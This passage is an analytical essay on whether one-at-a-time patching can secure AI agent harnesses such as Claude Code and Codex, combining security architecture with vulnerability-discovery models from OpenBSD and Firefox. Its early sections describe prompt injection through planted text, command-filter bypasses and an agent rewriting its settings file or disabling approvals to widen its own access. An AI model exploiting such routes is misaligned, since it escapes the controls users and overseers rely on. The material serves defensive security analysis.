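# Does patching AI agent harnesses one flaw at a time ever make them secure?

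## What an agent harness is, and what it would mean for patching to converge

An agent harness is the software around a language model that passes it input, runs its tool calls, stores its permissions and limits what it can access. A language model only produces text. The harness turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. The model and harness together make up an AI agent. The best-known harnesses are built for programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or the Cursor editor, a model can work through a whole software project, often on the user's computer and with access to the user's files and passwords.

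Like all software, harnesses have security flaws. Their makers mostly respond with enumerative patching, which means fixing each reported flaw separately and leaving in place the design that allowed it. The alternative is redesign, which changes the structure so that a whole class of flaw becomes impossible or harmless. Whether patching alone can ever be enough depends partly on how a harness works and on what counts as enough.

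The word "harness" has no settled definition. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight parts. Planning, memory, the interfaces to tools, and standing instructions help the agent work. The other four restrain or check it: the sandbox (a boundary that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach), the permission rules, the checks and logs, and the runtime that handles retries and timeouts. The model and the project it works on are not part of the harness. An engineer at the software company Red Hat uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and tools that help an agent do better work, and treats the sandbox as a separate layer. The broader definition is more useful for security because an attack can enter through one part and do its damage through another.

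### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness, Codex, handles a request such as a programmer asking why a test is failing. Codex assembles a prompt containing the question, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for approval, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something, such as run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) that prints a file. Codex runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single question can lead to hundreds of these rounds before the model produces an answer.

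The harness checks permissions after the model requests an action and before the action runs. According to the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness may apply policy rules at this point, validate the call's arguments, or stop and ask a human. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes rules that users can write to deny a tool call, ask for approval, or allow it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. Because the harness enforces these rules, written instructions to the model affect what it attempts but not what the harness permits.

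An outsider with no access to the machine can still influence this loop through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads to make it follow the outsider's instructions. The material might be a web page, a bug report or a comment in a source file. The model receives it in the same stream as the programmer's own request. The attack then needs a weak point in the harness, which could be in any of several places.

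A command filter checks the text of a shell command to determine whether it is safe, but a shell operation can be written in many ways, and a filter that recognises one can miss another.

Configuration files are a weak point because the harness often keeps its permissions on the same disk that the agent edits. Anthropic warns that if a user turns off the file restrictions in Claude Code's sandbox and lets commands run without prompts, a command can widen its own access on the next run by rewriting the settings file. Gertler and colleagues describe a slower version, in which an agent first loosens a test, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that governed the tool. The full loss of control may not be visible in any single step.

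Approval prompts rely on the attention of the person who answers them. Teachers at UT Austin warn in course slides of "prompt fatigue", and most harnesses offer an automatic approval mode that skips the prompts. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this mode in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They planted misleading material in coding tasks and ran the tasks in six harnesses with automatic approval on and off. The attackers achieved 95.6% of their intended effects with it on and 29.2% with it off. In the "off" runs, a second language model answered the permission requests, so the lower figure does not measure how a tired human would have done.

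A sandbox enforces its limits no matter what the user clicks, but only on what runs inside it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but not the built-in file tools, which follow the permission rules. Anthropic leaves the sandbox off by default. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. Security mechanisms are often off by default in agent harnesses. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten such mechanisms in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations, 109 of which users had to switch on.

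The last weak point is the connectors to outside tools, most of which use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Bolin notes that Codex does not sandbox these tools and leaves them to enforce their own limits. A supplier can also change a tool after the user has vetted it, and the tool stays trusted.

Permissions and sandboxes can fail separately. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys files inside its own workspace without authority, so the permission rules have failed even though the sandbox is intact. A strict approval policy is no help once a process has escaped the sandbox. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) argues that many severe harness failures are familiar software mistakes, such as following a file path out of its permitted folder or exposing a password, and that agents speed them up by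 chaining tools together. If this is right, the history of older software is a fair guide to part of the problem, though prompt injection has a weaker precedent.

### Flaws, fixes and classes

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent. A CVE is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability, or sometimes for several. An advisory is the maintainer's public notice describing the vulnerability and the version that fixes it. Counting CVEs or advisories doesn't give an exact count of flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), two flaws should get separate identifiers if maintainers can fix them independently, but one identifier if that is uncertain. When a fix is incomplete, the remaining flaw may get a new identifier or keep the old one. Two projects with identical code could therefore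 publish different totals.

A flaw class is a group of vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. How broadly to define one is a matter of judgement. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) attributes every attack on tool execution in the literature it surveys to a single cause, an inversion of trust. A class that broad gives an engineer little specific to defend against, while a class that covers only one spelling of one command is a single flaw. Useful classes fall between these extremes and group flaws that one structural change would fix.

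Suppose a harness maker wants to stop an agent from deleting files outside the project folder. The maker adds the delete command to a denylist, which blocks listed items and permits the rest (NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a blocklist). A researcher then reports that the same program gets through when the command is written another way. The maker adds the second form to the list, publishes an advisory and closes the report. This fixes the reported flaw without changing the design. The harness still relies on the text of a command to predict what it will do, and any form that nobody has reported still works. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its own product, saying that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

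In the redesign, the maker has the operating system run every command inside a sandbox that permits writing only in the project folder. The operating system then blocks the deletion however the command is worded, so the maker no longer has to think of every way to write it. But the sandbox is itself software and can have flaws, and tools that run outside it need some other restraint.

Replacing the denylist with an allowlist, which permits only listed items, may not amount to a redesign. The principle behind allowlists is sound, and Hegelich and colleagues quote Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in 1975 that access should rest on "permission rather than exclusion". But an allowlist that still judges commands by their text keeps the denylist's weakness. The command filter of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, was an allowlist, and in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit,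 Zhang and Gu (2026) trace a large family of bypasses to the premise that commands can be judged by their text.

### Three meanings of convergence

People who say that patching "converges" may mean one of three things. The first is that people stop finding new vulnerabilities, so the discovery curve (the count of vulnerabilities found, plotted against time or search effort) goes flat. The second is that the stock (the number of vulnerabilities in the software at a given time, found or not) becomes small. The third is that the risk of harm falls to a level users can accept.

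The rate of discovery, the number of remaining flaws and the risk of harm don't always fall together. Researchers may report fewer flaws because they have lost interest, even though just as many remain. A harness with few remaining flaws can still be dangerous if one of them gives an attacker control of the whole machine. Risk also depends on more than the code. For example, a harness with many flaws may do little harm if it runs on a disposable computer with no passwords and no network access.

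A simple equation shows how discoveries and stock relate. Let N be the stock. Let a be the introduction rate, the number of new vulnerabilities that code changes add per month, and let r be the share of the stock that people find and fix each month. Then the stock changes at the rate

dN/dt = a − rN

The stock of flaws, N, grows when a exceeds rN and shrinks when rN exceeds a, so it settles at N = a/r. At that point, the number of flaws found each month, rN, equals a, whatever the value of r. Better searching therefore reduces the number of flaws in the software, but in the long run it does not reduce the number found each month.

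If a = 5 and researchers find and fix 2% of the stock each month, the stock settles at 250 and discoveries run at 5 a month. If better tools then raise r to 20%, discoveries initially jump to 50 a month because the stock is still 250. After t months the stock is 25 + 225e<sup>−0.2t</sup>, and monthly discoveries are a fifth of that.

| Months after the tools improve | Discoveries per month | Stock |
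|---|---|---|
| Just before | 5 | 250 |
| 0 | 50 | 250 |
| 6 | 19 | 93 |
| 12 | 9 | 45 |
| 24 | 5 | 27 |
| Long run | 5 | 25 |

The code is no worse when fixes jump to 50 a month than it was the day before, and it is about to improve quickly, but someone who saw only the published fixes would think its quality had collapsed. Two years later, the number of hidden flaws has fallen by almost nine tenths, although the monthly count of fixes is back where it began. A rate of 5 discoveries a month can occur with 250 hidden flaws or with 25. The surge of Firefox fixes in 2026 could also be misread as a collapse in quality.

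Discoveries can also rise simply because the software is young. With r at 2%, the stock of flaws takes about 35 months to close half the distance to its resting level. A harness that started with no flaws and gained 5 a month would hold about 95 after two years and yield about 2 discoveries a month, with both numbers still rising. Claude Code and Codex's command-line version both appeared in 2025, so a rising count of advisories would not by itself show that their makers had become more careless.

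Discoveries will stop altogether only if a falls to zero. Freezing the code would achieve that, but harness makers have strong reasons to keep changing theirs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which the same model solved 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. Zhu and colleagues list about 4,000 code changes for Codex's command-line version, which was then less than a year and a half old. The other way to lower a is to redesign the harness. If one class of flaw accounts for 3 of the 5 new flaws each month and a redesign rules that class out, a drops to 2, and the stock settles at 100 with the old tools or at 10 with the new ones. Patching and redesign affect different terms of the equation, and a maker can do both.

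The equation simplifies by holding a and r constant, though a growing harness probably gains flaws faster than a stable one. It also treats all flaws as equally easy to find. In practice, people find the obvious ones first, so the last flaws take longer to find than the table suggests. Finally, the equation assumes that no fix introduces a new flaw.

A deeper difficulty is that the equation assumes a stock of flaws that someone could in principle count. This is reasonable for errors in memory handling, because each one a maintainer corrects leaves one fewer. It may not be reasonable for a filter that judges commands by their text. If there is no practical limit to the ways of writing a forbidden command, blocking one of them leaves as many as before. The whole filter could also be counted as a single flaw, which blocking individual commands never removes. Or the count could be zero, since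 the CVE Program's rules advise against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or the implementation has a specific mistake. The same filter can therefore have no flaws, one flaw or an unlimited number, depending on how they are counted, so a/r has no definite value for software of that kind.

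## The view that patching converges because flaws are finite

Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Mozilla's Firefox browser, thinks that patching can eventually reduce the number of flaws in software like Firefox to zero. In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Holley's essay on the result, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), ends with the claim that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will at last be able to find every one.

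Holley argues that attackers have had the advantage until now because they need only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Mozilla searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks it, but this covers some parts of a browser poorly. Expert researchers find what fuzzing misses by reasoning through the source code. They are scarce and the work is slow, so an attacker could spend months of expert time on a single flaw that fuzzing would never reach. If a machine can reason about code as well as the experts, every flaw becomes easy to find, and attackers lose that advantage.

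For this to work, the tools have to be as good at finding flaws as the best people. Holley reports that Mozilla has come across no kind of flaw, however complex, that humans can find and Mythos Preview can't. There must also be no deeper layer of flaws that only a future AI model could find. Holley doubts that such a layer exists, because an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the AI found, and because Firefox's developers built it in modules so that people could reason about whether each part is correct. In a footnote, Holley concedes that this could change. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complex for people to understand, and their flaws may become more complex as fast as the tools improve.

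The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agrees with Holley in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, but adds the condition that defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly.

The argument has a gap, because a scan that can find every kind of flaw may still miss individual flaws. An earlier scan with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. The 271 fixes came two versions later. Mozilla had improved both its methods and its AI model in between, but anyone who took the first scan as complete would have been badly wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published in May after monthly security fixes had risen from 20 or 30 to 423, says the team hasn't yet found all the old bugs.

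Mozilla doesn't rely on patching alone, either. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with objects that its privileged code shared. Mozilla froze those objects by default instead of fixing each case, and its logs later recorded the AI trying this route many times without success. Part of Holley's case for patching is that Mozilla can't stop work to rewrite decades of C++ code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, and that Rust would leave other classes of flaw in place.

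### Curves that level off

The idea that searching uses up a fixed supply of flaws is much older than AI. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, treated software failures as random events whose rate changes over time, and tried the idea on records of real failures. Researchers later applied their formula to vulnerabilities:

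m(t) = N(1 − e<sup>−bt</sup>)

Here m(t) is the expected number of flaws found by time t, N is the number present at the start (in the earlier equation, it was the number present now), and b is the share of the remaining flaws that people find per unit of time. The formula is the earlier equation with an introduction rate of zero. The rate of discovery is highest at the start and falls by the same proportion every month, so the total found levels off as it approaches N. If a program starts with 250 flaws and people find 2% of the remainder each month, they need 115 months to find nine tenths of them. At 20% a month, they need less than 12. Holley's argument amounts to saying that N is fixed and that AI has sharply raised b.

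Real vulnerability records often start slowly, because a new product has few users and few people searching it. Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, therefore favour an S-shaped curve, which follows from this equation:

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A sets the speed. The factor Ω grows over time and stands for rising attention. The factor B − Ω shrinks as fewer flaws remain to be found. The solution is

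Ω(t) = B / (BCe<sup>−ABt</sup> + 1)

where C depends on the count at the start. Discoveries speed up, peak at AB²/4 per unit of time when half of B has turned up, and then tail off. Alhazmi and Malaiya give two reasons for the flat end of the curve: fewer flaws remain, and people lose interest once a newer version appears. The ceiling B is therefore the number of flaws that people will bother to find, which could be well below the number that exist.

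Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted both curves to the public records of Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2. The S-curve fitted all three. The Goel–Okumoto curve failed on Windows 95 and fitted the other two, but it implausibly put N at about 5,630 flaws for each system, when the known counts were 50, 88 and 118. With N that large and b tiny, the curve is almost a straight line. The data showed no sign of a ceiling, and the repeated figure probably comes from the fitting procedure.

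A good fit to past data didn't guarantee a good forecast. The S-curve for Windows XP had a ceiling of 107.5 flaws, but the count had reached 173 by June 2006, according to Colorado State University (2006). The university counted this as a success because Alhazmi and Malaiya, who worked there, had predicted rapid growth. Red Hat 6.2 leveled off at 117 flaws, near its ceiling of 125. It was six years old by then, so the plateau could reflect either waning interest or a shortage of flaws.

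The best curve for forecasting flaw discoveries depends on the software's age. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested eight such curves on 30 major releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. A straight line gave the best forecasts in a release's first 12 months, and the S-curve did better from the second year on. A straight line has no ceiling, so a young product's discovery curve gives almost no information about how many flaws are left. Even if their code had not changed since release, Claude Code and Codex's command-line version would only recently have reached the age at which an S-curve becomes useful.

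### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

The best evidence that patching can deplete a stock of old flaws comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied 7.5 years of its history, covering fifteen versions from 2.3 (May 1998) to 3.7. They collected 140 vulnerabilities from OpenBSD's security page and four public databases, then examined the source code by hand to establish when each flaw entered it and when developers fixed it.

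At least 61% of the lines in the last version had not changed since the first. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) also dated from the first version or earlier. The two shares are nearly equal, so most reports seem to have involved old code because there was so much of it, not because it was worse than new code.

Ozment and Schechter call those 87 flaws "foundational". By definition nobody can add to them, so the finite-flaws view should hold here if it holds anywhere, and it did. People reported 58 of these flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73, and 18 to 38) don't overlap. Ozment and Schechter also applied a Laplace test, which checks whether the gaps between reports are growing by more than chance would explain, and found that the decline was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Eric Rescorla had earlier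 found no clear decline in three of four other operating systems.

The decline was slow, though. The median lifetime of a foundational flaw was at least 2.6 years, and the true figure is higher if many were still undiscovered. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching for flaws or how skilled they were. They also counted some bundles of fixes as a single flaw, and they warn that this could make the number of remaining flaws seem to fall faster than it did.

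They then tried seven curves from reliability engineering, and only a logarithmic one passed their tests. From it they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the foundational flaws. But Alhazmi and Malaiya point out that this kind of logarithmic curve keeps rising without limit, even as it flattens. The OpenBSD data are therefore good evidence that discoveries in old code slowed down, but much weaker evidence about how many flaws were left.

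The picture also changes when newer code comes in. Ozment and Schechter list the vulnerabilities by the version that introduced them and the version in which they ended. Leaving out the middle version, 3.0, their list gives these totals:

| Versions current when the flaw ended | Flaws in the original code | Flaws in code added later | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 (about 3.5 years) | 55 | 18 | 73 |
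| 3.1 to 3.7 (about 3.5 years) | 29 | 31 | 60 |

Flaws in OpenBSD's original code fell by almost half, but the total fell by only 18% because flaws in code added later offset much of that decline. Some offset was inevitable, since there was no later code at the start, but someone using OpenBSD in 2005 was exposed to both kinds of flaw.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 22 years of OpenBSD (263 vulnerabilities, 1998 to 2020) and added nine years of Firefox (1,630 vulnerabilities, 2011 to 2020). They dated each flaw by finding the release that introduced the lines its patch changed. In both projects, vulnerabilities per million lines of code generally fell from one release to the next. In newly added code, however, the density fluctuated without lasting improvement. Shi and colleagues conclude that both projects became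 more secure but that today's developers "do not necessarily produce more secure code". People were removing old flaws faster than developers added new ones.

A density can also fall because the code grows, and recent releases always look cleaner than they are because people have had less time to search them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, and the events of 2026 suggest that it was serious. In May, Mozilla described flaws that included one 15 years old and one 20 years old. Both were in Firefox during the years that Shi and colleagues studied, but no count made in 2020 could have included them. Old flaws were also turning up in other software. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research by a team that includes NIST researchers, examines a decade of public records and finds that people reported severe bugs at least ten years old several times more often in 2026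 than before. The earlier decline in discoveries showed that people were running out of flaws they could find with the tools they had. Holley can fairly reply that the tools are now much better and that those old flaws are finally being removed.

### From an operating system to a harness

OpenBSD's developers released a new version about every six months and left most of the code alone, but a harness can change every week. Nguyen and Massacci noticed that one version of Firefox could differ from the last by 30% of its code or more, and they argue that adding up flaws across such versions no longer counts the flaws of one program. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a mathematical study of AI-assisted bug-finding, makes the stronger claim that continuously updated systems "are not finite depletion systems", because new flaws keep arriving.

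Unlike the simple equation, the same study accounts for flaws that disappear before anyone finds them, when developers delete or rewrite the code that contains them. Constant rewriting therefore removes flaws as well as adding them, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

A rough calculation helps. Suppose that a program stays the same size and that new code is as flawed as old code, which is roughly what Shi and colleagues found. Let F be the number of flaws the program would have if nobody ever searched it, and let x be the share of the code that developers replace each month. They then introduce xF flaws a month. Flaws leave in two ways: people find and fix a share r of the stock, and a share x goes out with the old code. The stock settles at

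N = F × x/(x + r)

OpenBSD's developers changed or added 39% of the code in 7.5 years, or about 0.5% a month. The flaws had a median lifetime of 2.6 years, which means that people found about 2% of them each month. The other rows of the table describe an imaginary harness whose developers replace 10% of the code every month.

| Program | Code replaced each month | Flaws found and fixed each month | Flaws left, as a share of F |
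|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, roughly | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |
| Harness, same rate of discovery | 10% | 2% | 83% |
| Harness, ten times the rate | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Harness, twenty times the rate | 10% | 40% | 20% |

At OpenBSD's rate of discovery, patching would barely matter to this harness, because rewrites would remove most flaws before anyone found them and add new ones in their place. Its makers would have to find 40% of the remaining flaws every month to match OpenBSD. The 10% is only an assumption, and developers don't rewrite all parts of a program equally often. If they keep changing a harness's interface but leave its permission checks alone, the checks could behave much more like OpenBSD.

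Holley's conditions are also harder to meet in a harness. Mozilla attributes its success to a system in which the AI writes and runs test cases to prove that a flaw is real and throw out bad guesses. Many browser flaws are memory errors, which a checking tool detects automatically. A command that slips past a permission rule may not crash anything. To recognise it as a flaw, the AI has to know what the user wanted to forbid, and often nobody has written that down. A filter that judges commands by their text may not even have a finite number of flaws. The finite-flaws view is more convincing for the parts of a harness that resemble ordinary software, such as the code that keeps file paths inside a permitted folder.

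### Scanning each change before release

A good way for defenders to deal with flaws in new code is to search for them before the code reaches users. Mozilla said in May 2026 that it planned to have AI scan each patch as developers added it to Firefox, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. A harness maker could do the same.

If scanning catches a share s of new flaws before release, the introduction rate in the equation falls from a to (1 − s)a, and the stock eventually falls in the same proportion. For the imaginary harness with 20% monthly discovery, catching 80% of new flaws would cut the remainder from 33% of F to about 7%, well below the figure for OpenBSD. Rapid change would then be much less of a handicap. It could even help, because frequent releases get fixes to users sooner, which was Schneier's condition. Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in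 September 2026 (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

The reply depends on s being high, and nobody has yet published a figure for it. Firefox's developers already used beta versions and paid outsiders for bug reports during the years that Shi and colleagues studied, but these checks were not enough to make the density of flaws in new code fall steadily. The data end in 2020, before AI tools could do this work, so they don't show that AI scanning will fail.

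Some flaws will also be hard to see in a single patch, because a change can be harmless by itself but dangerous in combination with code written years earlier. The 15-year-old Firefox flaw depended on unusual conditions in widely separated parts of the browser. What a scan finds also depends on the AI model that runs it. After the jump from 22 fixes to 271, a careful maker would search the whole program again, not only the latest changes, whenever a much better model appeared.

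Firefox's recent releases don't yet settle the matter. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that version 159, released in October 2026, still came with 167 security patches. But by then Mozilla had begun publishing a separate advisory for each memory flaw it finds itself, instead of grouping them under shared CVEs, so the number isn't comparable with earlier advisory counts. It also mixes old flaws with new ones. If most of the 167 were many years old, Mozilla is still working through the backlog that Holley described, and the count should eventually drop. If many were in code added since the scanning began, the scans are missing too much.

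## The view that patching never catches up

The opposite view to Holley's is that a project can patch for decades without becoming much safer. This could happen because there are so many flaws that fixing a few hundred makes no real difference, because the remaining flaws keep getting harder to find, or because new code and bad fixes add flaws as fast as people remove them.

### A stock too large to dent

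Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) starts from the point that fixing a flaw hurts attackers only if one of them would have found it. If a program has 200 flaws and people will find 100 of them in its lifetime, the chance that anyone finds a particular one is about a half. If it has 10,000, the chance is 1%, and attackers who lose one flaw have thousands of others to look for. Nobody knows how many flaws a program has, but if the number is small enough for patching to matter, people should find new ones more slowly as a release ages.

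Rescorla looked for that slowdown in the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a vulnerability database run by NIST. He chose four operating system releases and counted the flaws found in each one during every quarter after its release. He then fitted a straight line to each release's quarterly counts. The p-value for a fitted line is the chance of seeing a trend at least that strong if the true rate were constant, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

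| Release | Flaws found | Change in the quarterly count, per quarter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | +0.06 | 0.59 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | −0.07 | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | −0.31 | 0.17 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | −0.63 | 0.17 |

None of the trends was significant. The Goel–Okumoto curve did no better, and the fitting procedure failed on Windows NT. A Laplace test showed improvement only at the end of each record, where Rescorla thought the data too incomplete to trust. He also tracked the flaws introduced into a wider set of programs in each year from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

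Finally, Rescorla pooled all the flaws, knowing that this would exaggerate any decline because new programs can't yet have old flaws. Even then, the number of undiscovered flaws took years to halve: he gives the half-life as 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another, and his fitted exponential curve implies 2.8. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. Because publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, he suggested moving some effort from routine bug-hunting to faster patching and recovery.

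Rescorla's failure to find a decline in the rate of flaw discovery is weak evidence that there was none. A rough calculation from Rescorla's Solaris figures gives a 95% range for the trend over seven years, from a fall of more than three quarters to a rise of about a quarter. Rescorla also had no measure of how hard people were searching, so growing interest in a program could have hidden a shrinking stock of flaws. Ozment and Schechter, who dated flaws from the source code, later found a significant decline in the discovery rate for OpenBSD's original code, so at least one program's stock of flaws was small enough for patching to reduce noticeably.

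Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, tested whether fixes were becoming rarer, as they should if easy flaws were running out. They matched published vulnerabilities to the code changes that fixed them, covering 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's products, 66 for the Apache httpd web server and 21 for Tomcat, a server for Java programs. Mozilla's rate of fixes fell by 93% from its 2007 peak, but Neuhaus and Plattner attributed this to Mozilla moving its work to a code repository they hadn't examined. The rate for httpd had been roughly constant since 2007, and the rate for Tomcat was rising. The Tomcat result is shaky because they couldn't match any of its vulnerabilities from before 2008 to a fix, so the rate in the early years looks lower than it was.

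Even a perfectly constant rate of fixes would be little evidence of how many flaws remain. In the simple equation, once a project has settled down, the discovery rate equals the introduction rate, whether 25 flaws remain or 250. Neuhaus and Plattner counted flaws in new code as well as old, so their result is better evidence that developers kept adding flaws than that the supply of old ones was inexhaustible.

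A more radical possibility is that the stock of flaws has no limit. Fractions are "dense" on the number line, meaning there is always another between any two, so removing a million of them leaves no gap. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers how software vulnerabilities could meet the mathematical definition of density. Flaws may well be dense in a filter that judges commands by their text, but this is harder to believe of memory errors in a fixed body of code.

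### Flaws that get harder to find

A finite number of flaws can still take an impractically long time to clear if they differ widely in how easily they appear. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) used methods from statistical physics to calculate how long.

Suppose that flaw i has a chance ε<sub>i</sub> of causing a failure in any one random test, and that developers fix every flaw a test reveals. The flaw survives t tests with probability e<sup>−ε<sub>i</sub>t</sup>. The expected number of flaws left, N, and the expected number of failures per test, E, are then

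N(t) = Σ e<sup>−ε<sub>i</sub>t</sup>  and  E(t) = Σ ε<sub>i</sub>e<sup>−ε<sub>i</sub>t</sup>

Each failure removes one flaw, so dN/dt = −E. Now take the quantity N + Et. Its rate of change is −E + E + t(dE/dt), which leaves t(dE/dt). This is negative, because E only ever falls. N + Et therefore never rises above its starting value, N<sub>0</sub>, the number of flaws at the beginning. It follows that

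E ≤ N<sub>0</sub>/t

This is a ceiling, and a program could do much better. If all its flaws were equally easy to find, E would fall exponentially, as in the Goel–Okumoto curve. But Brady and colleagues argue that large programs stay close to a curve of the same shape as the ceiling, E ≈ k/t, where k is a constant smaller than N<sub>0</sub>. This happens when there are about as many flaws with a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 as there are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and so on down. The number of flaws near a given ε is then proportional to k/ε, and

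E(t) = ∫ ε × (k/ε) × e<sup>−εt</sup> dε = k/t

After t tests, developers have fixed most flaws whose chance of causing a failure in a given test is well above 1/t. Flaws with a chance well below 1/t rarely cause failures, so most failures come from flaws with a chance near 1/t. Developers can fix those with further testing, but there are just as many at the next level of difficulty. This result holds only while some harder flaws remain, and it assumes that the style of testing doesn't change and that fixes add no new flaws.

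The table compares the two cases, with the failure rate after 10 months of steady testing set at 100. In the middle column, each flaw has the same chance of turning up, about 10% a month.

| Months of testing | Failure rate if flaws are equally easy to find | Failure rate if they differ widely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 37 | 50 |
| 50 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 |

Records of real software support the right-hand column. Brady and colleagues cite a review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, which found that failures fell as k/t. When E is k/t, the total number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of t, and only a logarithmic curve passed Ozment and Schechter's tests on OpenBSD.

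The slow decline helps attackers, who need only one flaw. Suppose k is 100, so people find about 100 flaws each time total testing grows by a factor of 2.7. An attacker who then does 1% as much testing as everyone before them has done can expect to find 100 × ln(1.01), or about one new flaw. If ten years of work by defenders made that total ten times larger, an attacker who also did ten times as much testing could still expect to find about one.

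### What AI search does to the curve

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found the same pattern when they measured the computing power needed to find flaws. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time, then rescaled the timings to estimate what a faster search would have found. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer would find the same flaws in half the time. But finding more flaws in the same time would require multiplying the number of machines again for each additional flaw. In their example, Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines could expect to find at most five more in a month.

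This follows from the k/t result. If the number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of the effort, the effort must grow exponentially for the number to keep rising steadily. This also helps defenders somewhat, because an attacker who uses the same tool can find all the flaws the defender has already fixed with little effort, but needs exponentially more effort to find any others.

If AI only made the same kind of search 100 times cheaper, defenders would find another 4.6 × k flaws for the same money (4.6 is the natural logarithm of 100). The surge would be temporary, because finding the next k flaws would again take 2.7 times as much search.

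AI could also make different flaws easy to find. Böhme and Falk's law applies to one fuzzer at a time, and a flaw that random inputs almost never trigger may be obvious to an AI that reads the code. The AI's search then follows a new curve with its own k. Brady and colleagues noticed this with human testers. When a team handed over software it had tested thoroughly, the next tester often found important bugs quickly.

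Firefox looks more like this second case, since AI found hundreds of flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. But Mozilla changed its methods along with its model, so the jump in fixes doesn't show how much came from better reasoning rather than more searching.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the new curves keep coming. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each advance in AI makes it possible to find a new set of hard flaws. AISLE sells AI bug-finding, so it has an interest in flaws being plentiful, though it accepts that the total is finite. Holley doubts that there is a deeper layer of flaws to find.

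An experiment could help settle this. Researchers could take a fixed version of a large program, run one AI model on it with budgets of $1,000, $10,000, $100,000 and so on, and plot the number of flaws found against the logarithm of the cost. A straight line would mean that each tenfold increase in spending still turned up about the same number of additional flaws. If the line went flat, and the next model then found almost nothing, Holley's case would be much stronger.

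### New flaws from new code

People can also fail to catch up because developers keep adding flaws. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, a study by Alexopoulos and colleagues that danakj (2024) quoted on a Chromium mailing list, measured the time between a flaw entering the code and its fix. Flaws lasted about four years on average, with about two for Chromium (the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser) and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as the simple equation assumes. At the four-year average, people fix about 2% of existing flaws each month. The true figure is probably lower, because the average excludes flaws that nobody has found.

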